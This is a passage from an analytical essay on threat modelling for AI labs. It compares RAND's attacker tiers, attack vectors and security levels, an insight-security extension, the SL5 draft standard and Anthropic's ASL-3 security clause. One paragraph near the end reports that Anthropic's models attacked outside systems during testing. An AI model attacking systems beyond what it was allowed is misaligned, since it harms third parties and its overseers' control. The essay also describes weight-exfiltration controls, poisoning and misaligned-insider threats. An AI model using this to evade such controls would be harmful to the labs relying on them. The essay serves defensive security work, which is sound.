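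The tiers also measure attackers by how many people they have, which made more sense in 2024 than it does now. A lone hacker who directs several hundred capable AI agents would count as OC2 by headcount and budget, but could try many more things at once than the definition accounts for.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

The third stage produced 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
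|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the lab hasn't got round to patching |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption or the login check itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending the model a prompt that makes its server run code |
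| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving a malicious device where someone will plug it in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the lab builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing a researcher |

Twelve of RAND's 38 attack vectors are in the physical and human categories. A team that applied STRIDE to a data-flow diagram would probably miss most of them, because the diagram has no element for a burglar or a blackmailer.

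For each attack vector, RAND searched for a real attack that had succeeded. It kept a vector if it found one, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public. The evidence includes the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch had been available for more than two years.

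Like ATT&CK, this test is limited to what somebody noticed, though the experts' testimony helps a little. RAND considered using ATT&CK's structure but decided against it, partly to focus on theft of weights and partly to spare readers outside the security industry the terminology. RAND's list can be short because the asset is fixed, and its 38 entries are much easier to work through than the 692 that ATT&CK produced for one sample design.

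### Reading the feasibility table

Nevo and colleagues score each combination of vector and tier from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range of an attempt's chance of success, from at most 20% for a score of 1 to more than 80% for a score of 5.

In candidate placement, the attacker gets its own agent hired by the lab. Amateurs, lone professionals and criminal syndicates (OC1 to OC3) all score 1, meaning at most a 20% chance of success. An ordinary state operation (OC4) scores 3, a 40–60% chance, and a top-priority one (OC5) scores 5, a chance of more than 80%. A lab worried only about criminals could reasonably give this attack low priority, but a lab worried about a determined state should expect that an attempt would probably succeed.

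The scores for exploiting an incorrect configuration, such as a storage folder accidentally left open, are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, from the weakest attacker category to the strongest. An amateur with $1,000 has a 20–40% chance of success, and a state with a billion dollars has only a 40–60% chance. The difference is probably small because the attack depends on a mistake by the defender, which more money can help an attacker find but not cause.

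These figures are estimates for an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security, roughly the first of the five levels, not for an AI lab. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if the attacker doesn't end up with them. The estimate also reflects whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying. For example, an armed break-in scores 1 for a criminal syndicate, which could presumably get the weapons but may not think the weights are worth an armed attack.

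It isn't entirely clear whether the scores describe the chances of an arbitrary actor in the tier, as in a note to the table, or of the actor in the tier who is best at that attack, as in the accompanying explanation. The two readings could give very different scores for OC3, which contains both hackers and unhappy employees.

Low scores can also mislead because each score is for a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues point out that many attempts raise the overall odds. Suppose a criminal gang has a true chance of 10% of succeeding with a vector. The vector scores 1, which Nevo and colleagues treat as likely infeasible, but if ten such gangs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

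### Where the numbers came from

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies, government specialists and people who study insider threats. The experts gave estimates, reviewed the draft scores, suggested corrections and then debated them at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND also ignored claims that known cases contradicted, such as that a group couldn't do something it had already done.

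The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking by the weaker tiers. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about spying, physical access and supply chains, which are the scores a lab worried about states would most want to rely on. Most of the experts agreed that nobody knew much about the AI-specific attacks. RAND marked those rows as likely to change very rapidly, and two years later they are the least reliable.

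RAND thinks its scores could well be too low. Several of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Studying Sandworm has the same limitation, because it relies on attacks that did become public. Asking people with access to secrets is a sensible partial remedy, though readers can't check what they say.

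### From scores to levels

In the final stage, the scores help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector.

| Tier | Vectors that first score above 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 |

The number of feasible attack routes rises most at OC3, when bribery, extortion and direct physical access become possible. A lab that goes from defending against lone professionals to defending against syndicates and insiders therefore has nearly twice as many routes to consider.

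(RAND is a little inconsistent about the last two rows. Its text gives eight vectors as feasible only for OC4 or OC5, its summary gives about a dozen, and the table contains nine. The ninth is military takeover, which scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for everyone else.)

The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
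|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, likely | Encrypting the weights where practical, multifactor login, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Most of OC2, likely | Weights only on servers, keys in a dedicated system, monitoring of copies, outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3, likely | Access only through an interface that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
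| SL4 | Most of OC4, likely | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of OC5, plausibly | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

In several places the measures seem to follow the scores quite closely. For example, organisational leverage, which means pressuring the lab through somebody with power over it, has the same scores as candidate placement. Both become feasible at OC4, and SL4 adds investor vetting and the integrity tests.

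But the rule doesn't account for SL5, because only one vector first becomes feasible for OC5, and it involves an army, which no lab is expected to repel. OC5 attackers mostly use the same routes as OC4 attackers, with better odds. The rating for candidate placement rises from 3 to 5, and the rating for getting into a network with no outside connection rises from 2 to 4. The lab therefore has to make its existing defences much stronger, but the table doesn't show by how much. The step from four layers of security to eight came from consulting experts, and RAND says that its benchmarks are informed by expert judgement and not directly implied by the earlier steps.

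The experts argued little about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed even more about the upper levels than about the upper scores. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave, a defence that relies on the weights being so large. Some called it incredibly useful and only slightly inconvenient, and others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

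The lower levels are a fairly reliable account of what security professionals expect, while SL4 and SL5 are informed proposals. A lab that has met SL2 can use SL3 with some confidence to plan its next steps, but many experts would change the list of measures for SL4.

### The same framework for insights

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the framework to algorithmic insights, keeping the attacker tiers but changing the asset. Changing the asset also changed other parts of the framework, so the choice of starting asset matters.

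The number of vectors rose to 44, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones are former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, surveillance from outside or inside the building, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning data so that a model stores secrets for later theft. The inherited 38 don't exactly match the original 38, however. Judging by their names, about eight of the 2024 entries are gone, including distillation, and about eight others have come in, such as seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants.

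Most of the additions involve somebody seeing or hearing something, which matters much more for ideas than for files measured in terabytes.

The scores came from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up work. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at more length. For each vector, the experts answered yes or no to two questions: whether an attacker could use it and whether the lab could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5.

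They then calculated gap scores, which compare the experts' ratings of attackers' capability with their ratings of the defences' strength. If, hypothetically, planting an employee scored 4 for capability at OC4 and the draft measures for that level scored 2, the gap would suggest that the draft was too weak. If the scores were reversed, the draft might be stricter than necessary. The researchers used the real gaps to adjust the 2026 levels, a check that isn't described in the 2024 method.

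But the scores in the two reports don't mean quite the same thing. In 2024, a 4 stood for a 60–80% chance of success. A 4 based on yes-or-no answers seems to measure agreement, showing that most of the experts thought the attack was feasible. If all 20 thought an attack would work a quarter of the time, they might all have answered yes.

The new levels are called insight security levels, or ISL1 to ISL5, and the original ones become weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5. The main difference between them is compartmentalisation. At ISL2, it is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 has formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired learns about only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

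The experts also rated several vectors, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, as feasible for attackers at every tier, including OC1. The lab has to deal with these whichever attackers it fears, so the attacker tier doesn't help it decide what to do. The row for incorrect configurations shows this pattern, and it seems to be more common for insights because they are in so many places.

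### A question with two blanks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organisation would probably need to secure insight X against an attacker with capability Y. They don't try to decide which insights deserve protection. The lab specifies the asset (X) and the attacker (Y), and the framework supplies the likely requirements.

Each security level covers every form an insight can take. RAND rejected having separate controls for each type of insight, such as training methods or prompting tricks, because the same insight can exist in several forms, and a control that suits one form may do nothing for the others. Covering every form is safer, but it can be wasteful. If an insight exists only in one locked document, the lab may not need most of the measures at its level.

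An organisation can also choose different levels for different assets. In the researchers' example, it might pursue WSL4 for its weights and keep its insights at ISL2, because it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. The burden of ISL4 is another good reason for this split. Many WSL4 measures affect the machines that hold the weights and the people who work with them, while ISL4 affects anyone who knows something valuable. It includes strict policies on international travel, reporting of personal relationships, and remote work only from approved fixed locations. A lab that publishes much of its research, or expects rivals to reach the same ideas within months, would gain little from these restrictions.

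Protecting insights at a higher level than weights would make much less sense. Each insight level includes the weight measures at the corresponding level, so a lab can't really have ISL4 with WSL2.

If the invented lab combines WSL4 with ISL2, its weights will be very hard to steal, and the intelligence service may turn to its researchers, who are protected only against opportunists. ISL2 is not meant to stop insiders, and a state willing to run an OC4 operation against the weights has the resources to bribe someone for the methods. The lab should therefore choose this combination only if it would accept losing its methods to such a state.

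### What the lab still has to model

RAND's framework combines assets, attackers and attack vectors well. Focusing on an asset limits the scope, which keeps the list of vectors short enough to use. The choice of attacker determines how good a defence has to be, which neither an asset list nor a diagram specifies. The team finds most threats by working through the vectors, a prepared list of attacks, which Shostack says an asset list lacks.

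Neither RAND nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed a particular developer's system. RAND considered model weights in five general settings, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped the settings because insights don't stay in well-defined places. As outsiders, neither group could have known how a particular lab is built.

For example, SL2 calls for keys to be in a dedicated management system, and a reviewer could tick that item because the invented lab has a key service. But if the service gives the key to any machine that requests it, the lab is still easy to steal from. Only an analysis of the lab's own design would reveal this flaw.

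RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its first recommendation is that developers write a security plan based on a comprehensive threat model. It chose fixed levels so that companies and policymakers would mean the same thing when they discuss security. Under more flexible frameworks, two companies can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND acknowledges the danger that a company given fixed levels may concentrate on the benchmarks and neglect its own needs.

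The share of RAND's 38 attack vectors that a lab has dealt with is a poor measure of its security, because the vectors are often independent routes to the weights. If a lab has dealt with 37 of them and the remaining one is a less secure copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy and ignore everything else.

RAND's list at least gives the lab a reason to look for such copies, which the asset, attacker and system teams had all missed. It includes "Additional (less secure) copies" as a separate vector, with scores of 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 across its five attacker categories, so an ordinary state operation has more than an 80% chance of benefiting from one at an average company. SL2 includes monitoring of copies as a defence, but the lab still has to find out where its own copies are.

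RAND's tiers could also fill the gap in Intel's method. The invented lab could add a column to its footprint showing the lowest tier that could gain each capability. For a customer who indirectly inspects the weights, that tier would be OC1, because anyone can open an account. For a researcher who rewrites the weights during training, it would be OC3. The lab could then work out from its own system which entries to remove first to reach a given level.

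## How the SL5 standard and Anthropic's policy turn targets and attackers into controls

A lab that adopts one of RAND's levels knows roughly how strong an attacker it should withstand, but its engineers still have to work out what to build. A published draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest level, helps with that, as does the security standard that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. Both begin with named attackers and something to protect, and a reader can follow at least some of the reasoning from there to particular controls.

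### An overlay on NIST's catalogue

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say they want AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and may not yet address all of the most dangerous threats.

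The draft SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for an organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them for a particular use and adds guidance. For example, one entry requires diverse technologies for whichever components the organisation names. Thiergart and colleagues name the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and require at least two in a row from different suppliers. This makes sense for this attacker because a state service whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge may well have found a flaw in one product, but is less likely to have found flaws in both.

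The draft has 43 controls. About sixteen concern the machines that hold the weights, five concern screening incoming data, and ten mostly refer to NIST's existing guidance on suppliers. Most of the rest concern buildings and staff. Labs would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions of the draft will map. NIST is separately writing its own overlays for AI systems from the same catalogue.

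### The attackers, the targets and the use case

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's project page, lists the group's steps in order: clarify the threat and map the attack surface, find the gap between today's security and SL5, then build prototypes to close it. The standard follows roughly the same order. Its main adversaries are operations in RAND's OC5 category, the best-resourced state efforts. These attackers may want a model that can do AI research, or to stop a rival from having one.

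Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of target:

- "covered models", whose abilities cross a threshold that the lab sets
- research and software that would help someone else build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or give it a backdoor
- outputs, which an attacker could use to distil or reverse engineer it

The lab has to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all four, which makes twelve combinations. The invented lab's asset table also had twelve entries, but it listed no attacks. The list of four is better because it pairs the inputs and outputs with the attacks that make them worth protecting. A team that started from it would be unlikely to overlook distillation or tampering, while a team that wrote down only "weights" might.

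The draft gives attack vectors much less space, listing six in one sentence, including insiders, physical intrusion and adversarial inputs, compared with RAND's 38. It has no table connecting each vector to the controls that address it, so a reader can trace a control back to a vector only where Thiergart and colleagues explain their reasons. They also count a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leave controls specific to it for a later version.

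The assumption that shapes the design most concerns how the lab uses its models, rather than attackers or targets. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research, and they expect it to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. They can therefore prohibit every connection to the outside. NIST's catalogue has organizations specify how they separate the publicly accessible parts of a system, and Thiergart and colleagues specify that there are no such parts.

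### The network and its enclaves

The result is an isolated network, the SL5 Network, which may link several sites over encrypted connections. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the covered models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training, inference and research on model internals. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. AI models can run research experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

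In Souppaya and Scarfone's data-centric method, a team traces where the data goes. Thiergart and colleagues instead decide where the weights may go, and a lab has to arrange its systems to fit. At the invented lab, the training job, the weight store and the inference service would share an enclave, and the most important trust boundary would run around all three. The team would no longer have to argue about whether to draw a boundary between the store and the service.

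A design like this also solves much of the problem of forgotten copies. A researcher could still make an extra copy inside the enclave, but she couldn't easily put one in a temporary environment outside it, because the connection would be too slow to carry the file.

The design, however, doesn't provide for the invented lab's customer. The lab could sell a less capable model from outside the enclaves, because the strictest rules apply only to covered models. To sell a covered model, it would need a copy of the weights somewhere the standard doesn't apply. RAND's SL5 makes an exception for production that the draft standard lacks.

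### Limiting bandwidth because weights are large

The limit on data leaving an enclave is the clearest case of a control that comes from a property of the asset. NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. Thiergart and colleagues observe that model weights should be much larger than anything an enclave needs to send out, and conclude that hardware should cap the rate at which data can leave. The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. They say that a lab will need other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the model.

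They don't specify the cap, which depends on the size of the model and on the lab's threat model, and they list the exact thresholds as an open question. Rough arithmetic shows why the question is hard. At one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to transfer out. That is a long time for a criminal gang, but OC5 operations can last for years. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, which would lower the model's quality somewhat. A copy a quarter of the size would take less than seven weeks.

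The cap would have to be about 63 kilobits per second to delay theft of the smaller copy for two years. At four bytes per token, uncompressed text would reach that limit at about 2,000 tokens per second, the output of about forty AI agents writing fifty tokens per second each. Automated research might use thousands of agents. These figures assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nobody notices for two years, so a real lab could probably accept a looser cap. The cap also needs to protect the model only for as long as it is worth stealing. But the cap is hardest to keep in the situation the standard is meant for, a lab whose models do much of the research.

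Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the lab could send less data out of the enclave by moving systems that use a lot of data inside, stripping out the model's reasoning before a reply leaves, or sending only high-level plans for weaker models outside to carry out. Training across several sites is harder to accommodate because each enclave has to stay in one facility, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues offer daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative example and acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible.

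The cap protects only large assets. A typical encryption key is 256 bits and would cross even the slowest of these connections in a few thousandths of a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the keys in secure storage on the AI chips, where the host computer can't read them. The cap also does little to protect research ideas, because they are small too.

The cap also applies only to outgoing data, so it can't stop poisoned data from coming in. Under the draft, all outside data has to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review whatever the screening flags, or a sample of it. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best detection available is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

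### Choosing the walls to suit the threat

For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for constructing rooms for highly sensitive intelligence. The rules cover continuous walls, soundproofing, alarms and shielding against stray radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues say the rules that apply to a lab depend on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, theft of research methods, and models acting on their own.

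The rules aren't labeled by threat, but some of the connections are easy to work out. Soundproofing protects conversations, so it matters a great deal if a spy wants research methods but hardly at all if the spy wants terabytes of model weights, which nobody could read aloud. Shielding is useful either way, since stray signals might reveal a key. Power and cooling systems are targets for a saboteur, although a thief would have little use for them. Whether separate secure areas may share those systems is another of the draft's open questions.

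This flexibility doesn't fit well with the list of targets, which includes research and software. The lab has to protect the integrity and availability of its assets as well as their secrecy. A lab that followed only the rules for theft of weights and keys would not protect everything the standard includes in SL5. The draft might be clearer if it treated theft of weights as a first stage and the full list as the standard.

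The chips raise a similar problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial suppliers' threat models for secure AI chips exclude physical attacks, which a state with access to a data centre might well attempt. A lab can't fix that after it buys the chips, so it has to persuade manufacturers to address physical attacks while they are still designing them. This is one reason the group started with work that has long lead times.

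### Grading people and grading assets

luiscosio, a user of the forum Hacker News who reported helping with the group's sensitivity levels, described them in January 2026 as a practical clearance system for a lab's assets. The lab labels its weights, training data, test sets, tools for agents and so on by how sensitive they are. Each label then determines who has access, where the asset can run, what the lab logs, and whether two people have to approve an action.

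The published standard instead has labs grade every position from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the position's access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the US government's form, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. SenL-3 adds reporting of foreign contacts, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions after the person leaves. The detailed definitions are in the separate framework document.

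Grading positions avoids the inventory problem. A lab already has a list of its positions for payroll, and that list is much shorter than a list of everything the people in those positions might access. The lab still needs to know which of its assets are sensitive, but for this purpose it can consider only covered models and critical infrastructure.

Grading assets, as luiscosio described it, brings back part of the problem with asset lists, since somebody has to list the test sets and configuration files before anyone can label them. It answers one of Shostack's questions about such lists, what the classification is for, because every label has consequences. A lab could also reduce the work by giving everything a default label and grading only the exceptions, but if the default is low, a copy of the weights that nobody recorded gets the weakest protection. Assigning protection by location,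 as a weight enclave does, is safer because strict rules apply to everything inside, whether or not anyone has listed it.

Two of the draft's rules seem to undo much of the grading. Every place from which someone can reach the SL5 Network must be inside a secure area called a Red Zone, and only people at SenL-5 may be in a Red Zone without an escort. Read literally, these rules would require a researcher who works on the network all day but never touches the weights to have the same clearance as a weight custodian or be escorted by one. This may just be a flaw in an early draft. But if most researchers ended up at SenL-5, the levels would no longer separate people who can reach the weights from those who can't.

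Private vetting under these levels also can't be as thorough as a government's. Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation, and leave open whether labs will need the government's help to resist state recruitment.

On the same forum page, another user objected that locking up the weights is futile if attackers can learn from the model by querying it. luiscosio replied that some of the work was moving away from assuming unrestricted access, towards isolated or very narrow channels for using a model. The draft takes a similar approach, which is much easier for a lab without customers.

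### Anthropic's threat modeling clause

Anthropic's security standard is a year older than the SL5 standard and had to work at a company with customers. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitments on safeguards for increasingly capable models. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic activated the level for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model needed those protections.

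ASL-3 has separate standards for preventing misuse and for security. The security standard aims to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights, so it sets the asset and the harm before threat modeling begins. Under the first of its four criteria, which covers threat modeling, Anthropic has to follow good practice, such as using MITRE's ATT&CK, to "establish the relationship between the identified threats, sensitive assets, attack vectors". It also has to capture the resulting risks to the weights and plan how to revise the analysis.

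The clause doesn't put threats, assets or vectors first. Anthropic's account of meeting it covers attackers, then assets, then attack vectors, but the asset step is very short because weights are the only asset listed. The company notes that its wider security programme also covers customer data and other intellectual property.

It considered six attack vectors: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, people who expand limited access, and the removal of data. These follow the stages of an attack, from the initial break-in (the first four) to getting the file out. A team could list much the same six for any technology company. Outside partners reviewed the threat models, and teams simulated attacks to look for gaps.

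Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls and describes four in detail. Three each respond to a particular attack vector. Allowing only approved programs on employees' computers addresses stolen or infected devices, extra review of code changes addresses supply chain attacks, and limits on outbound bandwidth address data exfiltration. The fourth requires a second person to approve any access to the model weights and limits how long that access lasts, so one compromised account is less likely to expose them.

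### Attackers chosen by how much the model would help them

The standard divides attackers into those it is meant to stop and those it isn't.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Private groups | Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
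| Employees | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have that access or can request it, and those working for a state |

RAND ranks attackers by what they can do, whereas Anthropic excludes the state programmes and the ten or so private groups because it expects testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists presumably has little to learn from a model that mainly helps beginners. Anthropic starts with a harm, identifies the people the model would help to cause it, and then chooses defences.

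That is a sensible way to set priorities for one harm. But a state could also steal the weights to study them or to help its own AI companies, and the standard wouldn't be meant to stop that theft. Someone else might later steal the weights from the state or be given them, and that person could be the kind of beginner the standard is about.

The exclusion of employees is broader than it first looks, because the line between "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders depends on access rather than skill. At the invented lab, the first threat all three teams found was someone adding code to the training run to send the weights outside. The researcher best placed to do this may well have access to a system that processes the weights, which would put her out of scope. Some controls would still hinder her, particularly the requirement for a second person's approval, but Anthropic did not promise they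 would be enough.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Before then, according to its page of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company said it would keep improving its protection against the excluded insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

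### The same limit on bandwidth, for two reasons

Like the SL5 group, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the places that hold its weights, because the file is large. Anthropic expects its limit eventually to be low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed. The SL5 cap is supposed to protect the weights even if nobody ever notices the theft, so it has to be much lower. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks.

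Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it says helped it detect and respond to attacks. The control came from a property of the asset, but the engineers had to learn more about the system to implement it.

A limit calibrated to the weights does little against a misbehaving model, because an agent that breaks into another company may need to send only a few short commands. Anthropic made further changes after its models attacked outside systems during testing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company said on 31 August 2026 that it was blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, which affects small transfers as well as large ones, and reducing the number of human and automated accounts that could reach the weights.

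### What the later versions kept

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section for the ASL-3 security standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, has no section for a security standard, and the only heading that mentions the safety levels is that of an appendix, "Notes on ASLs". Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals, Risk Reports on the company's models, and governance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has the same structure.

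The safety levels therefore remain, at least as notes, but the section that contained the threat modeling clause and the list of attackers is gone. The versions in between did not obviously restore either one. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 describe changes to capability thresholds, outside review and reporting, and don't mention which attackers its security should withstand.

One of the roadmap's former goals did mention attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to find ways around the company's own misuse safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The goal was about misuse, not theft of weights,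 but it shows that the company sets itself dated goals under the newer policy, whereas the older standard had criteria that a model's safeguards had to satisfy.

### What each one leaves to the engineers

| | SL5 draft | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed first | Top state operations, four kinds of target, and a lab that uses its best models internally | Theft of weights, and attackers whom the model would help to do harm |
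| Derived from that | An isolated network, weight enclaves, a bandwidth cap, secure buildings and vetting | Six attack vectors and more than 100 controls |
| Left to the lab | Which models count as covered, the size of the cap, which building rules apply, and the rest of its security baseline | Nearly all of the design, and how to show that it is good enough |

Thiergart and colleagues specify much of the system, which spares a lab some threat modeling but requires it to build a system very different from its current one. The lab would still have to analyse what its signed programs can do, because a series of individually harmless operations might together leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider this problem unsolved in current chips.

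Anthropic's standard could fit almost any existing system, so its effect depends much more on the quality of the company's own analysis. An outsider could fairly easily check whether a lab has two encryption devices from different suppliers, but checking whether Anthropic has "sufficiently" captured its risks takes someone who knows its systems. The standard therefore expects independent validation of the threat modeling. The SL5 draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings, and the group lists as an open question whether that certification would mean much.
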